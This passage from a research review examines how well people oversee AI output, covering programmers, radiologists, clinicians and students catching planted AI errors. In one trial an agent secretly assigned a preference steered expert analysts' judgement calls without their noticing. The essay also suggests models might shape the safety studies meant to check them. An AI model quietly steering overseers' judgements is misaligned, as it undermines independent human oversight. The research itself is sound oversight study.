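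When a failure is visible, the overseer has to repair the code but not find out whether anything is wrong. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, with 917 students on an introductory programming course. Their system planted small bugs in correct AI-written code and showed students the failing tests. Students often edited the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when the AI had failed because of a poor prompt. Such exercises give practice at repairing code, but the failing tests already show students that it is wrong.

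### Larger experiments on skill and AI use

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against an advantage for experienced programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, saw a series of functions with AI-written assertions and had to decide whether each assertion correctly described its function.

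Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but identified only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. In signal detection terms, a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, which indicates a bias towards accepting. The bias was a smaller problem than the trouble participants had telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 62% of the errors but rejected 38% of the correct assertions.

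In the worst case, only 10% spotted the error. The function was supposed to return the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each once. The faulty assertion required duplicates whenever a shared number appeared more than once in the first list. Neither of the examples in the function's documentation has a repeated number in its first list, so both would pass. As with refunds, someone had to think of an example that would expose the error, in this case one where the first list repeats a shared number.

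There was no evidence linking accuracy to developer experience, Python expertise, practice at writing assertions or use of language models. This weakens the case that programming skill helps, but it could still be consistent with the results of Dissanayake and colleagues for at least two reasons. First, most of the 86 programmers rated their Python as moderate or better, so the sample had few beginners for comparison. Second, accuracy was measured across both correct and incorrect assertions. If experienced programmers had rejected more of both kinds, they would have caught more errors without being more accurate overall.

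Participants took longer to catch an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than to wrongly accept one (97 seconds), even though they had nothing to repair. This makes it more likely that participants in the coding-agent experiment also spent some of the extra time finding the fault.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compares professional developers who learned their trade before AI tools were widely available, those who adopted them mid-career and those who have always had them. A developer's group did not reliably predict how secure their work was in coding sessions. But the groups differ in age and years of practice as well as in exposure to AI, so any benefit of longer practice could hide harm from AI use, or the reverse.

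In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students an AI tool that sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing the tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation is partly built into the measure, because a student who accepts everything will accept every planted error. It shows that some students reject suggestions less readily, but not that they are less able to tell a good line from a bad one.

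### Do programmers trust code more when they think an AI wrote it?

The Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it. Programmers seem less deferential to AI-written code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then told the participants, falsely, that a human had written one of the fixes. Some participants switched to that fix, though most ignored the information.

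In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made them look at the code for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but they did not scan it more thoroughly. Neither experiment measured how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether this wariness helps them catch errors.

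Records of real projects are just as hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes accepted into a sample of public projects had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-written code than about human-written code.

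These trends suggest that projects have become more careful with AI-written code. But Agarwal and colleagues also describe another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if teams now send more AI-written changes for review while each reviewer gives them less attention. Counting reviews can't show how carefully the code was checked, since a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it.

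### Business users checking an analysis

Many people who rely on AI-written code never look at it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether marketing and sales professionals could find flaws in AI data analyses from a plain-English account of the methods and results. They surveyed ten people and then another 18, none with professional experience in programming or data science. Each task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers could earn a bonus of 75% of their base pay.

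Even so, participants in the first survey did not consistently catch any of the flaws, though many took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, most participants did not notice that an explanation of peaks in sales ignored seasonal effects such as holidays, which any marketer should know about. Participants tended to comment on the method in general and seldom examined individual steps, much like the programmers who ran generic checks.

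The share of people who noticed one simple flaw varied with how the AI's method was presented. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the method was described in an ordinary paragraph, eight of nine when the researchers set it out in separate steps, and four of nine when they also listed technical alternatives for each step. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that clear steps help and extra technical detail distracts.

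Some participants judged the alternatives better than others, but this was unrelated to their professional experience or the time they spent. No programmers or data scientists did the same tasks, so the surveys can't show how much technical skill would have helped. They do show that a warning, a financial incentive and knowledge of the business were not enough.

### What newer models have changed

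In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model and 14 to work without one. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

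A larger experiment with a newer assistant did not find that harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) assigned 159 developers to use the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among those whose programs worked, average security scores out of 5 were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant. The tasks differed from those in the 2022 experiment, so better models are only one possible reason for the change in results. All three groups still left most of the security problems in place.

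Developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure code. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of passing a security test by 1.43 according to the paper's text, or 1.23 according to its results table. Developers with security experience did no better than those without it. They averaged 1.95, compared with 2.20 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their experience could be as little as having taken a course. The experiment also tested how well developers wrote code rather than how well they checked it, so its results don't separate the AI's mistakes that developers missed from the mistakes they made themselves.

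McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, directly tested how well the kind of people who train AI models find bugs in AI-written code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed it. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did.

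If anything, the comparison favoured the humans, because the contractors who planted the bugs were asked to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. Even so, reviewers with five years of experience did worse than the models. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely beat the models, but these reviewers were typical of those whose judgements trained ChatGPT.

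CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments and removed or edited them wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. This division of labour has become more important as models have improved. According to *Vibe Coding*, the best AI systems now find bugs more reliably than they fix them, and are weakest at telling which of the problems they report are real. Overseers therefore spend less effort searching for bugs and more effort judging an AI's claims about code, which is close to the task the 86 Python programmers did badly.

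AI reviewers also need to know what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests on functions that each had one planted bug. Some of the bugs broke a rule specific to an industry. One function calculated the insurance premium for part of a year by always dividing the annual premium by 365, when the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. The code looks correct, but for a $730 annual premium and 100 days of cover in a leap year, it gives $200.00 instead of $199.45.

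The AI reviewers' catch rates in these tests ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how easily the model could infer the rule from the code. Human reviewers are also limited by whether they know the rule or can infer it. An insurance clerk with basic Python might think to test a leap year, while an expert programmer who has never heard of the convention has no reason to.

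## Does expertise in the subject protect against an AI's wrong answer?

Domain expertise should help overseers outside programming too. Experiments in medicine mostly support this, since clinicians with more training tend to be better at resisting wrong advice. But even very experienced radiologists accept many wrong suggestions, and on difficult cases a computer aid can hurt the performance of the best readers more than anyone else's. Expertise has shown no clear protective effect on questions with more than one reasonable answer.

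### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

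| Readers | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice made readers in every group much less accurate. When the advice was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

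Experience seems to have made readers better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups still gave a wrong grade about a fifth of the time, which means they had rejected the correct advice. Inexperienced readers overruled correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones, roughly 20% of the time. That comparison slightly understates how often they spotted wrong suggestions, because BI-RADS has several grades and a reader could reject one wrong grade but choose another.

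The error rate in this early experiment was artificial, and a hospital would probably not keep a tool that got 30% of grades wrong. If readers behaved the same way whatever the error rate, inexperienced readers would be right 62% of the time when 30% of suggestions were wrong (0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%) and 77% of the time when 5% were wrong. Very experienced readers would be right 71% and 80% of the time, so the gap would shrink from about ten points to four. In practice, readers might catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer.

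Radiologists can be very vulnerable to wrong advice from an AI and still do better overall with one. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, reviewed by Sánchez, radiologists using a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

### Radiology residents at two stages of training

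Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much stronger protective effect. They tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

The residents read 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the scan and an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, some residents saw a suitable estimate and the others saw a misleading one. The table shows how often they recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

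| | Right AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who could also tell that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. Each figure for cancers comes from only 25 answers, so the advanced residents' apparent improvement after wrong advice is a difference of two answers.

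The residents resisted the AI better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, probably because its answers were easier to check. The residents read a description of the scan, so they did not have to spot or interpret anything in an image. The wrong risk estimates were also 33 to 80 percentage points away from the suitable ones. A resident who knew what the described features meant could see that a low risk estimate did not fit them. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to judge the features first, and the AI's suggested grade may influence that judgement.

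The experiment can't show which part of the training helped, because all the advanced residents had both more years in the specialty and the breast-imaging rotation. The early-stage residents also knew less to begin with. Even when the estimates were correct, they chose the correct BI-RADS group only 57.3% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the advanced residents.

### Diagnosing autism with faulty software

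Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper contrast in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, but it is based on very few decisions. They gave each of 21 clinicians the records of four real children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

| Correct decisions | Software right | Software wrong | No software |
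|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 |
| Clinicians who had finished training | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 22 |

Leroy and colleagues found that the effect of wrong advice differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031). But if we compare only the decisions where the software was wrong, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. One correct answer from a trainee would have raised the trainees' accuracy from 0% to 25%.

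The wrong advice also covered only two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's record saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion decided correctly, as did three of the six who read the record without the software. Since the record contained the answer, some of these errors may have come from skimming a long file.

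It is also unclear whether skill protected the trained clinicians. Without the software, they were right 68% of the time, almost the same as the trainees' 65%. But they were much more confident, averaging 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.92 for trainees. Confident people are harder to talk out of an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues suggest that trained clinicians may sometimes be too sceptical, since they did worse than trainees when the software was right. That difference is only two decisions, so it could easily be chance.

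Years in a profession may matter less than skill at the particular task. Among the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI, work experience made no difference to the results.

### When a computer aid hurts the best readers

*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without predictions from a real AI system, to find out which of them gain most from AI. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected a radiologist's performance. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's errors strongly affected performance, and radiologists did worse when its predictions were inaccurate.

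The result for AI tools doesn't support the view that AI experience helps or the view that it hurts. But Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of assistance, not how many of the AI's errors each radiologist caught.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) found that a computer aid made the most skilled mammogram readers worse at detecting difficult cancers. The study reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms both with and without the aid, which marked suspicious areas. For 45 relatively easy cancers, the aid increased the detection rate of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points. For 15 difficult cancers, it reduced the detection rate of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites this result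 as evidence that professional experience does not remove bias.

Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings, so the fall is equivalent to missing a cancer in about 13 more of them. The researchers grouped the readers and the cancers after the fact, using thresholds taken from the same data, so regression to the mean could account for part of the decline among the six. The aid was also much older than the AI systems hospitals use now. Even so, there is reason to expect this kind of result.

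### Why skilled people can have more to lose

A reader who is nearly always right has little room to improve, and an aid that misses a difficult cancer can do harm only if the reader would have found the cancer without it.

Suppose a reader working alone is right with probability *u*. When an AI gives advice, the reader adopts it with probability *s*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise keeps the original answer. Then:

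accuracy after right advice = u + (1 − u)s

accuracy after wrong advice = u(1 − s)

The table applies these formulas to an invented beginner and an invented expert who are equally easy to sway, with *s* = 0.3.

| | Alone | After right advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, easy case | 80% | 86% | 56% |
| Expert, easy case | 98% | 98.6% | 68.6% |
| Beginner, difficult case | 10% | 37% | 7% |
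| Expert, difficult case | 60% | 72% | 42% |

On a difficult case, wrong advice lowers the expert's accuracy by 18 points and the beginner's by only 3, because the beginner had few right answers to lose. On an easy case, right advice raises the beginner's accuracy by 6 points and the expert's by less than 1. If the aid is usually right about easy cases and wrong about difficult ones, the result resembles what Povyakalo and colleagues found. Yet in every row, the expert is right more often than the beginner on the same kind of case, so experts can still be the better people to check the advice even when wrong advice lowers their accuracy more.

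The same formulas show who should benefit overall. If the AI is right with probability *p*, its average effect on accuracy is:

effect of the AI = s(p − u)

An AI therefore helps readers who are less accurate than it is and harms readers who are more accurate. Experience predicts the benefit only as far as it predicts *u* on the cases at hand, and years in the job may predict it poorly. But the formula can't fully explain what Yu and colleagues found. If everyone were equally easy to sway, weaker radiologists would consistently gain more. They didn't, so some of them may have ignored good advice or been swayed mainly when the AI was wrong.

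We can also estimate *s* from the mammogram experiment, since it equals the difference between a group's accuracy after right advice and after wrong advice. This gives 0.60 for inexperienced readers, 0.57 for moderately experienced ones and 0.37 for very experienced ones. Their accuracy without advice would then have been about 49%, 57% and 72%. The model is crude, since real readers probably defer more when they are unsure, but these estimates suggest that experience made readers both more accurate and harder to sway.

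People who are hard to sway can miss correct answers when the AI is the better judge. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, some with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Access to the model therefore gained physicians only 2 of the 18 percentage points available.

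### Noticing an error and acting on it

An overseer has to notice an error and then do something about it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both steps with 12 people from Taiwanese universities who had teaching experience. The participants watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

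The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, leaving 26 valid planted errors. They told participants to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but did not mention the planted errors. Participants disagreed with 44% of the errors and with 10% of the scores that were correct to within a point. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

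These figures give a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. The participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions, whose sensitivity was about 0.6, but they were more reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and no reluctance to object, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly rejected 29% of the correct scores.

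Participants seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. That is usually the right response to a planted error, because participants had already scored the video themselves and had no reason to change their score if they decided the AI was wrong. Only about 17% of the revisions on planted errors went towards the false score and away from the correct one, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings.

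Answering first may have helped here, though it did not protect the physicians listening to heart sounds. In practice, the effect of noticing an AI's error without reporting it depends on which score the school or company uses. Staying silent does no harm if the participant's own score counts, but if the AI's score goes through unless someone overrides it, the result is the same as if nobody had noticed the error.

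The experiment provides little evidence about expertise in the subject, however. Participants needed a degree and teaching experience, but not knowledge of the physics, biology, mathematics or computer science in the videos. The researchers also left out planted errors that required outside knowledge to spot. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI judge caught this, but all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it.

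Some of the missed errors may also reflect reasonable disagreement about the correct score. Participants' own first scores agreed only moderately with each other, and a single researcher set the correct scores after reading the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues got almost the same detection results when they used the participants' average or median score as the correct one, so the findings do not seem to depend on the choice of standard.

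### Expert analysts and a randomly chosen opinion

Expertise may also affect how much work people hand over to an AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who completed a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. With 20 people, this is suggestive at best, but it shows why the amount of work completed is a poor measure of oversight.

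In that test, some solutions were clearly invalid, but much expert work involves choosing between several reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert makes these choices, deciding what to measure and how to interpret the evidence, while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each participant used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend or end a farm advisory programme.

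The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists from the trial's materials.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
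| Which farms to assess | All members | Farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option but to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

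Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If each person's four choices were independent, about 55% of participants would follow the agent on all four, compared with 6% by chance.

KIberblick reports that on 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, so many participants may have had no opinion to defend. Taking a side first offered little protection, because participants who had done so still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement from the agent raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, compared with agreement.

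A coin flip also set which final recommendation the agent favored, but the direct effect of that preference was smaller (17 points) and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

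IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, and nearly all of them followed the agent most of the time, so it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. They were also experts in the method but new to the subject. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on whether to measure yield by land or by cost.

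The trial did not include a human adviser, so it can't show that people defer more to AI than to a colleague. A persuasive colleague who spoke first might have had just as much influence.

### Why following the agent was not a missed error

Neither option was a mistake, so these participants did not miss an AI error. If the advisory programme raises the harvest per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 5%, yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.06 / 1.05 = 1.0095). IT之家 reports that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare would therefore recommend extending the programme, while one who measures yield per unit of cost would recommend ending it, and both calculations would be correct.

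Catch rates and false-alarm rates therefore have no meaning here. A person with no strong preference can reasonably take an adviser's suggestion, and a good argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. Random assignment let Herdagdelen and colleagues measure the agent's influence without deciding which answer was right. They compared how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often people chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points.

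The agent also seems to have reduced real errors. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. An overseer who counted only errors would reasonably be pleased, but would not notice that a coin flip had settled most of the judgement calls.

This matters for oversight because an expert's approval normally counts as an independent opinion, and it adds little if the expert mostly adopts the agent's preference. The problem grows when many people use the same model. KIberblick describes a separate check in which an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred analysts followed that agent, they might appear to have reached the same conclusion independently when their agreement came from the model. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that this could also happen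 in AI safety research, where models' own preferences might shape the studies meant to check them.

Asking the experts afterwards would not reliably reveal the agent's influence. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may not have been hiding anything, since people asked to justify a choice naturally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it.

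But experienced people sometimes deny being influenced. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The false prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

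Reviewing the finished work may not help either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to analyse an immigration dataset that 42 teams of human researchers had studied. The agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, yet 78% of them passed review by a majority of independent human experts. The reviewers were not necessarily careless, since many of the analyses were defensible, but they could not tell from a single report how many other defensible analyses would have given a different answer. The paper proposes having AI agents run many plausible analyses, so that readers can see whether the reported result is typical or unusual.

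## Does teaching people about AI make them better at catching its errors?

Most of the comparisons so far involve people who already differed in how much they knew about AI. They may also have differed in age, education, trust in machines and workload, any of which could affect how many errors they caught. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites an experiment on how clinicians choose antidepressants. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". The unfamiliar clinicians may also have been busier or less senior, so the result doesn't show whether familiarity caused the difference. The comparisons between groups of Greek teachers have the same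 weakness.

Randomly assigning people to take a course about AI avoids this problem. The people who take the course should be much like the people who don't, so any later difference in how often the two groups catch errors must come from the course or from chance. These trials can't show how years of working with AI affect people, but employers can use them to judge whether a course is worth the time.

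Studies so far suggest that short training courses can change how people use AI, but they don't show that people learn to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. One small trial suggests that a course may just make people reject more of its answers, both right and wrong.

### Trained physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

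| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice got about 62% of the other three diagnoses right, nearly 29 points below the group with error-free advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors misled only those participants, the gap among them was about 41 points.

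That gap includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, because the comparison is between the two and no group worked without ChatGPT. Some physicians may have ignored a wrong recommendation and then made a mistake of their own that correct advice would have prevented.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to an AI's errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. If faulty advice would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points, the course halved the drop, but if it would have lowered them by only 7 points, the course doubled the drop. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial whose 60 participants had all received AI training, leaves the same question open.

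To find out, researchers would need to assign some physicians to the course and others to no course, then give half of each group faulty advice:

effect of training = drop without training − drop with training

This would take more people than the original trial, whose estimate of the drop in reasoning scores was uncertain by about 6 points either way. Even with 88 physicians, the difference between two such drops would be uncertain by about 8 points (5.7 × √2). With only 22 physicians in each group, the original trial was also poorly suited to showing whether experienced doctors resisted the errors better than junior ones.

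### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Puppart and Aru did include an untrained group. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. The control text described the chatbot and its strengths. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT generates answers, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. Students then saw eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT-4o, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

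The table converts the published averages into catch rates and false-alarm rates, with the signal detection measures calculated from them.

| | Control text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Correct answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
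| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Students who read the longer text rejected more of ChatGPT's answers, both correct and wrong, but only the increase in correct answers they rejected was statistically significant (p = 0.025). They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, though with so few students that could be chance.

The students also seem to have often rejected answers without knowing what was wrong. After rejecting one of ChatGPT's wrong answers, they picked the right answer from the four others in 22 of 69 cases (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

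Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should have made them reject more wrong answers too. But their trial was too small to rule out such an aversion. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the change in catch rate that runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 27. If students had kept a sensitivity of 0.73 and only become more suspicious, a false-alarm rate of 36.8% would go with a catch rate of about 65%, a rise of 21 points, which is inside the interval.

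The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. Equally impatient students could stay in the control group, so the exclusions may have made the trained group look more careful. The average student spent about four minutes on the longer text, so the study tested only a very small amount of teaching.

Puppart and Aru describe two earlier experiments with better results. In one, a short text warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to accept its wrong advice. In the other, a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

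Simply telling people to be sceptical seems to work less well. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI that got worse as the experiment went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

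Teaching can make people more selectively cautious, at least in what they intend to do. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, but no less willing to ask lower-risk ones. That distinction is useful, but someone who has learned it may still believe a wrong answer to a lower-risk question.

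### Teaching people where a model fails

A course could teach people which kinds of question an AI gets wrong, rather than warning them generally that it makes mistakes. For example, it might advise them not to use a particular model for linear equations with one variable. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice exam questions. Learning the model's weaknesses did not help people answer more questions correctly with its assistance.

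Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first asked whether there were any failure patterns worth teaching, using two measures for each type of question:

coverage = errors on this type of question / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors on this type of question / correct answers on this type

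Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on fractions, and gets 40 other fraction questions right. Fractions then have a coverage of 30% (30/100) and an error ratio of 0.75 (30/40). A pattern with low coverage misses most of the errors, and teaching one with a low error ratio would make people distrust many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong on at least a third of the questions that fit the pattern.

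Such patterns did exist in a set of school maths problems, where five skills accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. But for the newer GPT-4o, only one skill met the threshold, and it accounted for 11.2% of errors. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning about the other 89%. If the errors of better models are generally harder to group, this kind of teaching will become less useful as models improve.

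The 2023 lessons may also have been inaccurate. Mozannar and colleagues used software to find and describe the failure patterns. When Stringham and colleagues compared descriptions made with this method to known patterns, the average match was never above 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Showing GPT-4o the errors and asking what they had in common did better in five of seven comparisons.

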